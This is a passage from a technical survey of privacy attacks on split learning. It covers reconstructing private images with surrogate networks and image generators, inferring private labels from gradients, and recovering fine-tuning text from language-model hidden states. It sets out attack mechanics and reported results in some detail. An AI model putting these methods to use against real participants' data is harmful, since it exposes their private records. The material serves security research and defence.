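FORA uses no private data, labels or g, yet it beats PCAT on both measures in seven of the eight rows. The clearest gain is at the third layer on CIFAR-10, where FORA scores 0.622 and PCAT scores just below 0.3, the threshold for a recognisable image. On faces, both attacks score above 0.3 at the first two cuts and below it at the others.

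The exception is the fourth layer on CIFAR-10, where FORA's structural similarity is 0.030, lower than PCAT's and even UnSplit's. Its signal-to-noise ratio is also lower than PCAT's, at 10.45 decibels against 11.08. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* calls this an anomaly and points out that FORA still has the best perceptual score. But that score, 0.628, is also poor, and none of the three attacks recovered a recognisable image.

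The failure may occur because the attack only matches distributions. In a convolutional network, location helps constrain the code, but at this cut pooling has shrunk the 32 × 32 image to 4 × 4 maps, leaving 16 positions, compared with 64 at the third layer. Each position covers more of the image, and its 256 channels allow more wrong codes with the right statistics. However, PCAT, which does use the server's layers, also failed there, so the client's network may simply have discarded too much of the image by that depth.

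FORA was also sensitive to its set-up. When *LightSplit* reran it on undefended CIFAR-10 training, with 16,384 values of smashed data per image, the reconstructions had an LPIPS of 0.467. The original result was 0.252 at layer 2, the cut with smashed data of the same size. The two papers may have computed LPIPS with different networks. *LightSplit* also used the U-shaped form of split learning, but that should not affect an attack that ignores the server's layers.

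### What each attack assumes

SDAR and FORA have each beaten PCAT, but the published results don't show which of the two is stronger. *LightSplit* ran both, but with a different network and cut for each. At the cuts with the smallest smashed data in the SDAR and FORA papers, the server received 4,096 numbers per image. SDAR produced recognisable pictures from ResNet-20, while FORA failed on MobileNet. The two tests used different client networks, public data and attacks, so they can't show which of these caused the different outcomes.

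The assumptions are easier to compare. The table also includes MAERA, the 2025 attack that adds a discriminator to a PCAT-like surrogate.

| Attack | Auxiliary data | Server's layers g | What ties the surrogate to the client's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | None | Not used | Known architecture; a search for inputs that reproduce the smashed data |
| PCAT | Labelled | Used throughout training | Classification loss through g |
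| SDAR | Labelled | Used throughout training | Classification loss through g, and a code discriminator |
| MAERA | Labelled | Used after training converges | Classification loss through g, and a code discriminator |
| FORA | Unlabelled | Not used | Discriminator and MMD |

The surrogate attacks depend little on knowing the client's architecture. When the server used a plain convolutional network to imitate ResNet-20, SDAR's error after block 7 rose from 0.0212 to 0.0258. That was a mild test, because the plain network was the client's own design without its skip connections (shortcuts that carry a block's input past its layers), so it had the right depth and width. In FORA's stricter test, surrogates from three different families of network gave similar reconstructions.

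Since FORA has no classification loss, its training wouldn't correct a code with its sign reversed if the distributions still matched. Yet it works well at shallow cuts, and its surrogate's codes came much closer to the client's than PCAT's did. This is probably because real smashed data are far less symmetrical than the toy example. Each channel has its own average, spread and correlations with the others, so swapping two channels changes the distribution. Many networks also replace negative values with zero, so reversing a channel's sign usually changes which values become zero. The statistics may therefore determine most of the code in shallow layers. They may not in deeper layers, and the server's layers would then provide extra evidence that FORA doesn't use.

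In SDAR, the classification loss alone left an error of about 0.06, and adding distribution matching reduced it to about 0.02. The reverse experiment, using SDAR's code discriminator without the classification loss, is missing. It would show how much g contributes once the distributions match.

### Newer passive attacks

Later work has mostly combined these signals in new ways or assumed a stronger attacker. Because MAERA starts late, the server has a fixed client to imitate, but it loses the sequence of earlier versions of g that helped PCAT.

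According to Liu and colleagues, FSA first trains an autoencoder, then learns to translate the client's smashed data into the autoencoder's code, which the server can decode with the decoder it already has. This resembles the hijacking attack, but uses a translator instead of false gradients. The translator is a cycle-consistent network, so translating a code there and back must return the original. This requirement rules out translations that merge different images, but not the sign reversal, because reversing a sign twice also returns the original.

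Other recent attacks avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the attacker can query the client's layers. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes FIA-Flow, which attacks trained networks split between two parties. It trains on matched pairs of images and smashed data, so the attacker does not need a surrogate. It first aligns the smashed data with the code of an existing image autoencoder, then refines the result.

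Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry*, also let the server query the system, but they aim to copy the client's layers despite defences that disturb the smashed data. Their attack, VENOM, finds which codes are neighbours and trains the surrogate to reproduce both the individual codes and their neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods help because they can survive a disturbance that shifts single codes. A server in the standard setting could also compute neighbourhoods for the client's codes, but it would not know which auxiliary images belong in each one.

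*Stealing Data from Active Party in Vertical Split Learning* describes PASTA, an attack that uses a surrogate in the opposite direction. The parties hold different facts about the same people. The "active" party holds the labels, and the "passive" party supplies only features. PASTA lets the passive party steal the active party's data without ever receiving its smashed data. The passive party makes a rough guess from correlations between the two parties' features, then builds a shadow copy of the whole system that imitates the gradients the server sends back. These gradients are the only messages the attacker receives, so PASTA uses them where SDAR and FORA use smashed data.

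In fine-tuning, the parties often start from a public model, so the server may know the client's layers almost exactly before training begins. The surrogate then has much less to learn. Wang, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that this setting differs from what inversion attacks usually assume, and ask whether such attacks still work.

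## What do image generators add to the reconstruction?

SDAR and FORA use discriminators mainly to bring the surrogate's codes closer to the client's. Adversarial training can also produce a model of realistic images, which helps because smashed data from deep layers no longer determine the whole image. If the same code fits a face with a thin moustache and a face without one, a decoder that minimises squared error returns a blurred average of the two.

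The model in question is a generator, G. It learns by competing with a discriminator that tries to tell its pictures from real ones, and it ends up able to turn a short list of random numbers, the latent code, into a realistic image. An attacker can train G on public faces or download one. The attacker then looks for the latent code l that lowers

‖f(G(l)) − z‖²,

where z is the smashed data under attack. The search of He and colleagues adjusted pixels directly, with only a preference for smoothness to keep it away from noise. Here, every candidate already looks like a face. The search is also much smaller. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, while the latent code of StyleGAN, the family of generators that most of these attacks use, usually has 512. The drawback is that the search can only return pictures that the generator is able to draw.

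### GLASS and GLASS++

*GAN You See Me?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks on split inference, in which the network has finished training. He and colleagues attacked the same setting under the name collaborative inference. The attacker knows the weights of f, which Li and colleagues argue is realistic because the service provider usually has the whole network before dividing it.

StyleGAN generates an image in two stages. A mapping network turns the latent code into a list of style settings, and a synthesis network then generates the image, using a copy of the settings at each layer. GLASS searches the inputs to both stages, the latent code and the style settings.

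1. It adjusts the latent code to lower the difference in smashed data, with penalties that keep the code in the range the generator learned from and the picture smooth.
2. It converts the best code into style settings, makes ten copies of them, and adjusts each copy separately.

Small changes to the latent code alter the whole face, which helps the search escape poor solutions early on. The ten copies of the code then allow corrections layer by layer and can produce faces that no single latent code would.

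At deep cuts, GLASS tends to get stuck because the smashed data contain little information about where things are in the picture. GLASS++ therefore starts from a better guess. The attacker runs public images through f and trains an encoder to predict the ten copies from the smashed data, then refines the prediction by searching.

The main tests used a ResNet-18 that classified 64 × 64 CelebA photographs as attractive or not. The private photographs came from 3,000 people, and the generator learned only from photographs of other people, so it could not have memorised the private faces. With the network split after the third block, GLASS++ reached an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.833 over 40 images, against 0.685 for a decoder trained on queries.

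### Searching inside the generator

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* that GLASS makes too little use of the generator. Their attack, progressive feature optimisation (PFO), also requires the weights of f. It tries many random latent codes, improves them, and then works through the generator one block at a time, from the early blocks that set a face's overall appearance to the later ones that set its fine detail. At each block, it adjusts the internal feature maps as well as the style settings, and passes the result to the next block.

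Searching over the feature maps gives much more freedom, so the search can produce unrealistic faces. PFO therefore limits the sum of the absolute changes at each block. When Qiu and colleagues removed this limit, SSIM at the deepest cut fell from 0.697 to 0.587. The perceptual distance (LPIPS, where lower is better) rose from 0.223 to 0.348, which was worse than leaving out the block-by-block search (0.301).

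The table gives SSIM for attacks on the same kind of network.

| Attack | Shallowest cut | Middle cut | Deepest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 0.731 | 0.603 | 0.310 |
| Decoder trained on queries | 0.764 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| GLASS | 0.885 | 0.801 | 0.636 |
| GLASS++ | 0.924 | 0.833 | 0.736 |
| PFO | 0.945 | 0.857 | 0.697 |

Qiu and colleagues did not compare PFO with GLASS++, so the GLASS++ scores come from Li and colleagues. The two papers appear to use the same cuts, since their scores for the other attacks agree to within 0.02. By these scores, PFO is the best attack at the two shallower cuts and GLASS++ is the best at the deepest, where plain GLASS does no better than an ordinary decoder.

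Faces suit this method because cropped portraits resemble one another. On CINIC-10, which contains animals and vehicles, PFO's SSIM fell from 0.362 at the shallowest cut to 0.162 at the deepest, even though the attacker knew f.

### A generator for images of any kind

*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) replaces StyleGAN with Stable Diffusion, a public model that can generate a wide range of pictures. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Each time, the attacker estimates the finished picture, runs it through f, and steers the process towards a picture whose code is closer to the target.

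DRAG was tested on CLIP and DINOv2, two public image encoders that many applications use unchanged, so anyone can download f. With the cut after the last of CLIP's twelve transformer layers, DRAG reached an LPIPS of 0.186, compared with 0.579 for GLASS. The test used 30 images, ten from each of three collections.

Split fine-tuning of a public model can create the same conditions. If the client keeps its layers frozen, the server could use DRAG to reconstruct the training data. If the client also trains its layers, the public copy matches them less closely as training goes on.

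### What a server must add during training

GLASS, PFO and DRAG assume a trained network whose early layers the attacker knows. In ordinary split learning, the client's layers f are hidden and keep changing. The server therefore has to build a surrogate f̃ during training, save smashed data from a time when f̃ matches f, and search for the latent code l that minimizes ‖f̃(G(l)) − f(x)‖².

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* combines FORA with StyleGAN. The server needs only unlabelled public images and a generator for the same domain, and it does not need to know the client's architecture. The paper shows reconstructed CelebA faces that look better with StyleGAN than without it, but gives no scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

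Li and colleagues' tests show how much the results depend on the surrogate. With the cut after the second block, GLASS reached an SSIM of 0.876 when the attacker knew f. When the attacker could query f but did not have its weights, GLASS could not compute gradients through f and had to search by trial and error, and its SSIM fell to 0.504. A decoder trained on queries scored 0.757, so an attacker with only query access would do better without the generator. With neither weights nor queries, GLASS used a surrogate and scored 0.392, compared with 0.152 for a decoder trained on a surrogate. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to a better surrogate, which they trained on the task with public data before attaching it to the server's layers, instead of starting from random weights. The comparison therefore does not show how much the generator itself helped. Their surrogate had no discriminator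 to align its codes, so FORA's surrogate might support a better search.

The search also takes much more computation than a decoder. GLASS takes 20,000 steps per image, each with a forward and backward pass through the generator and the client's layers, while a decoder needs a single forward pass. At that rate, reconstructing the 162,770 private photographs in FORA's CelebA experiment would take more than three billion steps. A server would probably use a decoder on everything and the generator only on a few records of interest.

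### Does the generator invent what it shows?

A generator returns a convincing picture whether or not the smashed data support it. If the attacker knows f and the search finds a close match to the smashed data, the reconstruction agrees with the private image in everything f preserves. The generator fills in the details f discards. For example, if f keeps the shape of a face but not the colour of the eyes, the reconstruction will have an eye colour typical of the public faces.

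With a surrogate, a close match shows only that f̃ gives the picture the right code, so a mistake in f̃ can produce the wrong face. The generator should prevent some of these errors. For example, a surrogate with its sign reversed makes an ordinary decoder output photographic negatives, but a face generator cannot produce a negative, so the search would end with a poor match, warning the server. There would be no such warning if the surrogate confused two realistic features, such as a beard and a shadow.

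Lei and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on invented detail. They replaced Stable Diffusion with a model trained only on pictures of bedrooms, then scored the reconstructions by LPIPS and by their similarity to the originals, measured with DINO, a separately trained image network (the maximum similarity is 1).

| Cut in CLIP | LPIPS, Stable Diffusion | LPIPS, bedroom model | DINO similarity, Stable Diffusion | DINO similarity, bedroom model |
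|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Layer 6 | 0.047 | 0.157 | 0.978 | 0.944 |
| Layer 9 | 0.097 | 0.394 | 0.965 | 0.815 |
| Layer 12 | 0.186 | 0.494 | 0.933 | 0.725 |

At layer 3, the choice of image generator hardly matters, so the detail must come from the smashed data. At layers 9 and 12, much of the quality depends on using a generator trained on similar images. The drop in quality with a generator trained on bedrooms may overstate how much of the detail the matching generator supplies, because the bedroom generator can also steer the search away from the correct image.

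Comparisons with ordinary decoders also suggest that, at deep cuts, a generator gives a sharper picture that looks more like the original overall but is no closer to it pixel by pixel. At layer 12, a decoder trained on queries had a higher multi-scale SSIM than DRAG (0.744 against 0.674) but a much worse LPIPS (0.362 against 0.186). On faces after the fifth block, GLASS++ and the decoder had the same signal-to-noise ratio, 16.1 decibels, but GLASS++ had a better LPIPS (0.293 against 0.377).

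These results do not show whether a reconstructed face is recognisable as the right person. Li et al. and Qiu et al. report image-quality measures, not whether a face-recognition system would match the reconstruction to the private photograph. DINO similarity is closer to a measure of content, but images of two different people in similar poses could also score well. Testing whether reconstructions preserve attributes such as eye colour would require a baseline. If 70% of the public faces have brown eyes, a generator that always produces brown eyes will be right about 70% of the time on similar private faces. Pasquini et al. inferred gender by applying a classifier to hijacked codes, without generating faces, so their result does not test whether reconstructions preserve attributes.

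Some measures would not detect that a generator had invented an image. *SoK* (2025), a systematic comparison of reconstruction attacks, scores sets of images separately from individual ones. For sets, it uses the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two collections. A generator that produced random faces without using the smashed data could score well on that measure, so only comparisons with the particular private image count as evidence of a leak.

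*No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) makes a stronger version of the objection for a related attack, which recovers training data from the weights of a finished network. In one experiment, the training points lay on a sphere of radius 1, and the attacker started the search from spheres of different radii. The error grew as the starting radius moved away from 1. The paper concludes that without prior knowledge of the data, the conditions a trained network satisfies do not necessarily reveal its training set. Smashed data are a much more direct source, because the server receives a separate code for each record. The results at layer 3 also show that a poorly matched prior can be enough for reconstruction when the cut is shallow.

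### A malicious client with a generator

A client can also use a generator to attack other clients without seeing their smashed data. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) introduced this attack for federated learning, where every participant receives the full network. The attacker trains a generator, with the shared classifier as its discriminator, to learn what a class held by another participant looks like. The generator G learns to lower −log p(G(r)) for random inputs r, where p(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class for an image x.

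The attacker also tampers with the training by labeling its generated images as a different class and training the shared network on them. The victim's network then has to learn finer distinctions to tell the real class from the imitations, and these distinctions help the generator. Hitaj and colleagues compare the process to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's corrections without seeing the face.

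Pasquini and colleagues adapted the attack to U-shaped split learning with an honest server and a malicious client. The client has the current f and h, and it can pass generated images through the whole network with the server's help. The generator needs a fixed discriminator, but the server updates g after every batch. The client therefore multiplies the gradient it sends to the server by 0.00001, so that g barely changes, and multiplies the gradient it gets back by 100,000. This works because shrinking the gradient that enters g shrinks the one that leaves it by the same factor. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size, could partly undo the trick. The client alternates these steps with ordinary training steps on mislabelled images.

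With ten honest clients and one malicious one, the attack produced recognisable MNIST digits and faces from the AT&T collection of photographs of 40 people within 10,000 iterations. A server might notice the tiny gradients, but a batch of easy examples also produces small gradients, and the attacker can choose a less extreme scaling factor.

The generator learns the features that the network associates with a class, so it does not recover individual records. How much this reveals depends on the class. In the AT&T test, each class was one person, so a typical example was a portrait of that person. For CIFAR-10's horses, Hitaj and colleagues' attacker learned only that the class contained animals, probably horses. In their example of a hospital whose records all come from cancer patients, the attacker would see nonexistent patients who all have cancer.

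## How are private labels recovered?

The attacks described so far recover the client's inputs, but the labels can be just as sensitive. In the U-shaped form, the client keeps the labels and the last layers, h, so the server sees neither the labels nor the network's predictions. But the server still has the gradient that comes out of h and the weights of g, which that gradient has adjusted throughout training, and both depend on the labels.

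### What the gradient gives away

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the scores is p − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the probabilities for three classes are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the third class is correct, the gradient is (0.2, 0.5, −0.7). Only the correct class has a negative entry, so anyone who receives this gradient can read off the label.

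Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, used this against systems in which the label owner runs no layers and adds up the class scores that the other parties send. They recovered every training label on all six datasets they tried.

The U-shaped form is harder to attack because the gradient passes through h before the server receives it. If h is a single fully connected layer and w_c is its list of weights for class c, the server receives

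Σ_c p_c·w_c − w_y,

where w_y belongs to the correct class. Early in training, the probabilities are nearly equal, so this gradient is almost the same for every example of a class, and the examples fall into clear groups. With a second layer in h, the gradient also depends on how that layer responds to each example, which blurs the groups.

UnSplit's results fit this explanation. For each example, UnSplit tries every label on a clone of h and picks the one whose gradient is closest to the real gradient. Gao and Zhang found that it was 100% accurate on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 when h had one layer. With two layers, its accuracy fell to 9.1% on MNIST and 8.1% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes.

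### A surrogate for the last layers

PCAT does not depend on reading the gradient. The server trains two surrogates, f̃ for the client's first layers and h̃ for its last, with the real g frozen between them. It uses its own labelled data and lowers the loss ℓ(h̃(g(f̃(X′))), Y′). It then takes the private smashed data and computes

Ŷ = h̃(g(f(X))).

The real f and g process the input, so h̃ only has to map the output of g to labels. Inferring labels can therefore take less data than copying the whole network, which also depends on f̃. The table shows results for both on a U-shaped network in which the client holds the first two layers, plus the last two on MNIST and the last one on CIFAR-10.

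| Server's labelled images per class | Accuracy of inferred labels | Accuracy of the copied network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 82.7% | 72.3% |
| MNIST, 5 | 96.6% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 19.3% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 | 89.1% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 93.2% | 93.3% |

Gao and Zhang compare the attack's 96.6% on MNIST with UnSplit's 9.1%. A network trained only on the server's own images is a more informative baseline. It reached 63.4% on MNIST with five images per class and 74.2% on CIFAR-10 with 250 per class, so the attack added 33 points on MNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. The server's images again came from the private training set, so a server with only public images might gain less.

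Zhu and colleagues tested SDAR and PCAT with separate auxiliary data on a ResNet-20. The client's final part of the model, h, contained only the last pooling layer and the fully connected layer. The server had as many labelled images as the client.

| Dataset | Guessing | SDAR, cut after block 4 | SDAR, block 7 | PCAT, block 4 | PCAT, block 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 88.7% | 15.5% |
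| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 75.2% | 73.8% | 45.3% | 2.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 41.2% | 37.2% | 33.3% | 1.0% |
| STL-10 | 10% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 24.3% | 18.1% |

SDAR recovered CIFAR-10 labels with about 98% accuracy at all four cuts. PCAT's accuracy fell as the cut moved deeper and varied widely between runs. With the cut after block 5, its accuracy averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to g having fewer weights at deeper cuts and therefore leaking less about the private data.

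The SDAR paper does not report how well a classifier trained on the auxiliary data alone would do, and with that much labelled data it would do well. The paper that introduced ResNet-20 reported about 91% accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 images after training on 50,000. SDAR's 98% is higher, probably because f and g trained on the images whose labels the server is inferring and already separate them well by class. On CIFAR-100, SDAR inferred 74% of the labels correctly, while the network in vanilla training classified 96% of its own training images correctly.

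### Why SDAR gives itself wrong labels

SDAR replaces some labels in the server's own data with random ones to stop h̃ from memorising the data. With a replacement probability of 20% and ten classes, about 18% of the labels end up wrong, since a random label is sometimes correct.

The surrogates may memorise the auxiliary data because the server can check h̃ only on its own data. Its discriminator compares the codes of f̃ and f, but nothing compares h̃ with h. The surrogates can therefore reach near-zero loss on the auxiliary images without behaving like the client's layers. When Zhu and colleagues removed the random labels, SDAR's label accuracy dropped sharply, in the worst case to nearly zero.

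An accuracy near zero is stranger than one near 10%, because it means the surrogate was consistently wrong. One possible explanation is that f̃ and h̃ learned errors that cancelled out when they were used together. For example, f̃ might map cats to the features that g processes as dogs, and h̃ might label the result "cat". The surrogate would then label all the auxiliary data correctly but label the client's real dogs as cats.

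Random labels discourage this kind of overfitting. The server draws new ones for every batch, so the surrogates cannot memorise them. Random labels also penalise overconfidence. With 18% wrong labels, a surrogate minimises its average loss, at 0.87, by giving the true class a probability of 82% and each other class 2%. A surrogate that gives the true class 99.9% has an average loss of about 1.64. The best replacement probability varied from 10% to 40% between settings.

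### When the attacker holds the inputs

In a different arrangement, one party holds the inputs and runs f, and another holds the labels and runs g. For example, an advertising company might know who clicked on an advertisement, while the shop knows who bought something. Researchers often call this vertical federated learning, as they do the arrangement between the bank and the online shop. The input owner can be the attacker, and its attack is easier than a U-shaped server's because it owns f and can run any input through it.

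Fu, Zhang and colleagues call their main attack model completion. After training, the attacker adds a few new layers to f and trains the result on a handful of labelled examples. It also uses its unlabelled inputs through semi-supervised learning, in which the model predicts their labels and is trained on its own predictions. The attack works because the gradients from the label owner have already trained f to extract features useful for the task.

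In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Fu, Zhang and colleagues cut each photograph down the middle. The attacker had one half, and the label owner had the other half and the labels. To see how much the trained f contributed, they repeated the semi-supervised training from random weights. The table shows accuracy on the 50,000 training images.

| Labelled images | With the trained f | From random weights |
|---|---|---|
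| 10 | 65.5% | 11.6% |
| 40 | 80.2% | 17.0% |
| 120 | 84.1% | 18.7% |
| 320 | 85.4% | 32.9% |

With 40 labels, most of the 80.2% clearly came from split training, but the baseline is weak. It started from random weights, and the researchers removed image augmentation (training on flipped and cropped copies) from the semi-supervised method so that it would work on other kinds of data. An attacker could probably do better than 17% without taking part in split training by starting from a public image model.

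The attack was less impressive on Criteo, a set of advertising records with two classes. With 100 labels, it reached 68.3%, compared with 71.3% for the full network and at least 50% for guessing.

An attacker can make f more informative by manipulating its own weight updates. In the active version of the attack, it enlarges an update that points in the same direction as the previous one and shrinks an update that reverses direction. Its layers then learn faster than the other party's, so g comes to rely on them more. This raised label accuracy from 80.2% to 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 78.2% on CINIC-10. The full network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.8% to 81.4%, a drop the label owner would be unlikely to notice.

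Model completion remains a standard threat for new defences. *VMask* (2025) and *LADSG* (2025) both describe it in their threat models.

### Matching gradients without any labels

Model completion needs labelled examples, which the advertising company may be unable to get because a user's profile doesn't show whether they bought the product. *ExPLoit* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2023) instead uses the gradients that the input owner receives during training. Its attacker knows the number of classes and how common each one is, but not the design of g.

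During training, the attacker saves every code z and the gradient ∇L that came back for it. It then creates a surrogate g′ for the label owner's layers and a list of adjustable probabilities y′ for each example's unknown label. It runs each saved code through g′, computes the gradient ∇L′ that this pretend label owner would return, and adjusts both g′ and y′ to lower

E‖∇L − ∇L′‖ + λ_c·E[H(y′, p′)]/H(P) + λ_p·KL(P‖P′).

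The first term makes the pretend gradients match the real ones. The middle term is the cross-entropy between the guessed labels y′ and the predictions p′ of g′, divided by the entropy of the known class frequencies P. It pushes each guess towards a single class and towards agreement with g′. The last term penalises guesses whose overall class frequencies P′ differ from P.

The attacker repeats this with up to 500 settings and keeps the one whose gradients match best. The attacker can measure that match without the labels, whereas Zhu and colleagues chose SDAR's settings by how well the attack worked.

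After ten passes through the data, *ExPLoit* recovered 99.5% of the labels on CIFAR-10, 94.4% on CIFAR-100 and 80.6% on Tiny ImageNet. The next best attack on CIFAR-10 was 32 percentage points behind. Model completion with four labels per class reached 61.3% on CIFAR-10 and 15.3% on CIFAR-100.

The extra terms matter most when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, the attack's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 60.8% without the class frequencies and to 17.0% without the cross-entropy term. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked almost perfectly with gradient matching alone. The attack also did worse when the label owner held more layers, and moving three of the network's residual blocks to the label owner cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 65.7%.

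About 90% of the clicks in Criteo's purchase records did not lead to a purchase, so always guessing "no purchase" would be right 90% of the time. *ExPLoit* was right 99.7% of the time. A much simpler attack did about as well using only the length of each gradient. If the network predicts a 10% chance of purchase, the error (predicted probability minus label) is 0.1 for someone who did not buy and −0.9 for someone who did, so buyers produce gradients about nine times as long. The simpler attack works only with two classes of very different sizes, and Kariyappa and Qureshi gave it the best possible threshold, which a real attacker would have to guess.

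*ExPLoit*'s scores measure how well it groups examples by class, without checking whether it gives each group the right label. Renaming the classes and reordering the last layer's weights to match leaves every gradient unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell from gradients alone which group is "cat". One labelled example per class is enough to identify the groups, as are the group sizes if the classes are unequal. *LEA* (2026) describes an attack that needs no auxiliary data and searches through possible labellings, using computation that grows with the cube of the number of classes. For ten classes, the cube is 1,000, compared with 3,628,800 possible ways to label the groups.

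In U-shaped split learning, the server could in principle use the same gradient matching against h, because it has the codes that enter h and the gradients that come back, just as the input owner does with g. In this setup h is usually small, and *ExPLoit* worked best against small networks.

### Do the labels have to follow the images?

In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that model completion and clustering attacks succeed mostly because the labels in standard benchmarks match the natural groups in the images. An attacker who finds the groups can therefore infer the labels. To test this, the researchers merged classes to create new tasks, such as sorting MNIST digits into odd and even. Model completion's score on MNIST fell from 93.9% to 18.7%.

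Most of that fall comes from how they adjust the scores. Guessing is easier with fewer classes, so they divide each accuracy by the new task's guessing rate and multiply it by the original task's. On a two-class task, a perfect attack would score 100 ÷ 50 × 10, or 20%. The reported 18.7% corresponds to an actual accuracy of 93.3%.

A fairer adjustment is to measure how much of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy the attack closes. On MNIST, it closes 93% of the gap on the original task and 87% on the odd and even task. On CIFAR-10, the share rises from 22% to 34% when the ten classes are merged into five. Clustering did fail on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where it scored slightly below guessing on two of the three new tasks. The results therefore support a narrower warning about clustering and provide little evidence against model completion.

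Liu, Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that each layer's output contains more information about the labels than the layer before. The proof assumes that the label depends on the input only through the network, which holds for the network's predictions but not for the true labels. A layer computes its output from its input, so it can make information about the true label easier to use but cannot add any.

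Their experiments on where to cut the network are more convincing. Moving three layers from the attacker to the label owner reduced model completion's accuracy from 52.8% to 26.5% on CINIC-10 and from 83.9% to 64.5% on SVHN, with little change in the network's own accuracy. On MNIST, the attack's accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 93.9%. But moving layers to the label owner leaves the input owner with fewer, which makes its inputs easier for a curious label owner to reconstruct.

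## Does the attack work on language models?

Language models are often easier to attack than image classifiers because the company running the server usually supplied the model. The server therefore starts with a close copy of the client's layers and rarely has to build a surrogate client from scratch.

### How a client and server divide a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its hidden state. A stack of blocks updates the hidden states, and an output layer then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In models that generate text, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it.

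Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised collection of text. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) mostly tested LLaMA2-chat-7B, which has 32 blocks. The client held the private text and ran the embedding layer, the first six blocks, the last five blocks and the output layer, while the server ran the 21 blocks between. Training changed only the LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the model's frozen weights to save memory. The smashed data are the hidden states after the sixth block, which contain 4,096 numbers per token.

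### A surrogate that needs no training

An honest-but-curious server in this setting knows the architecture of the client's layers and their starting weights, but not how fine-tuning changes them. Chen and colleagues call this semi-white-box access. They assume that fine-tuning changes the weights too little to alter the features an attacker needs, so the public layers can serve as the surrogate f̃. Using these layers also removes most of the ambiguity about channel order and sign that hampers attacks on image classifiers, because the client and the surrogate start from the same weights.

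Text is also easier to recover because each token comes from a known list. LLaMA2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so about 15 bits can identify one. An attacker can tolerate small errors in a hidden state as long as the right token remains the best match. Chen and colleagues compressed each hidden state to 32 numbers and still recovered about 40% of the text.

*Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2025) applies the same reasoning to an image generator that takes text prompts. A user might fine-tune it on three to five photographs, which weakens attacks such as PCAT because the server has few training steps to learn from and little idea which public images to collect. The server can avoid both problems by using the first layers of the pre-trained model as its surrogate. Wang and colleagues found a much higher risk of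 leakage than with conventional image models.

Public weights may be less useful for other image models. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an image transformer, a decoder built on its original weights got steadily worse, while a similar decoder for a language model kept working.

### Scoring recovered text

Chen and colleagues mainly use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If m is the length of that sequence, and the original and the reconstruction have n and n̂ words, then

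ROUGE-L = 2m / (n + n̂).

If the private text is "transfer 500 dollars to Anna" and the attacker recovers "transfer 900 dollars to Anna", four of the five words match in order, so the score is 0.8 even though the amount is wrong.

ROUGE-1 counts matching words in any order. The token recovery rate is the share of original tokens that appear in the reconstruction, also in any order. BLEU combines the shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four words, so it is much stricter about short texts. The example has no matching run of four words, so it scores 0 unless the evaluator smooths the counts. The BLEU scores below therefore can't be compared with the ROUGE scores.

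Some measures based on meaning give high scores even to random text. BERTScore, for example, compares two texts' representations in another language model. In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) scored random tokens against private text and got a BERTScore of about 0.75, but a BLEU of 0.

### Inverting the hidden states

The simplest attack by Chen and colleagues follows the usual steps, except that the server does not train a surrogate. The server runs auxiliary text through the public copy of the client's layers and trains a decoder to recover the tokens from the hidden states. The decoder is a small recurrent network that reads the hidden states in order and outputs a probability for every vocabulary token at each position. The server then applies the decoder to the client's real smashed data.

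Even a decoder with a single linear layer scored 0.77 on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, compared with 0.84 for the recurrent network. A simple decoder can therefore often recover a token from its hidden state. Liu and colleagues attribute this kind of leakage to residual connections, which add each block's input to its output and so carry the original token through the network.

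Reconstruction scores were above 0.9 at shallow cuts and generally fell as the client kept more blocks. BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words instead of generating text, leaked less than the generative models.

The choice of auxiliary text matters most for rare words. Chen and colleagues marked names, dates and other sensitive items in news articles and scored only those items. The decoder scored 0.96 when its auxiliary text came from the same news collection with the items replaced by similar ones. It scored 0.74 when labels such as "person" replaced the items, 0.43 when it trained on PIQA and 0.39 when it trained on programming exercises. Chen and colleagues describe their scores across datasets as consistently above 0.5, but the last two are below that. The decoder seems to learn tokens largely one by one, so it does poorly on names that rarely appear in its auxiliary text.

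### Adding the gradient

BiSR, the full attack by Chen and colleagues, improves the decoder's output in two further stages.

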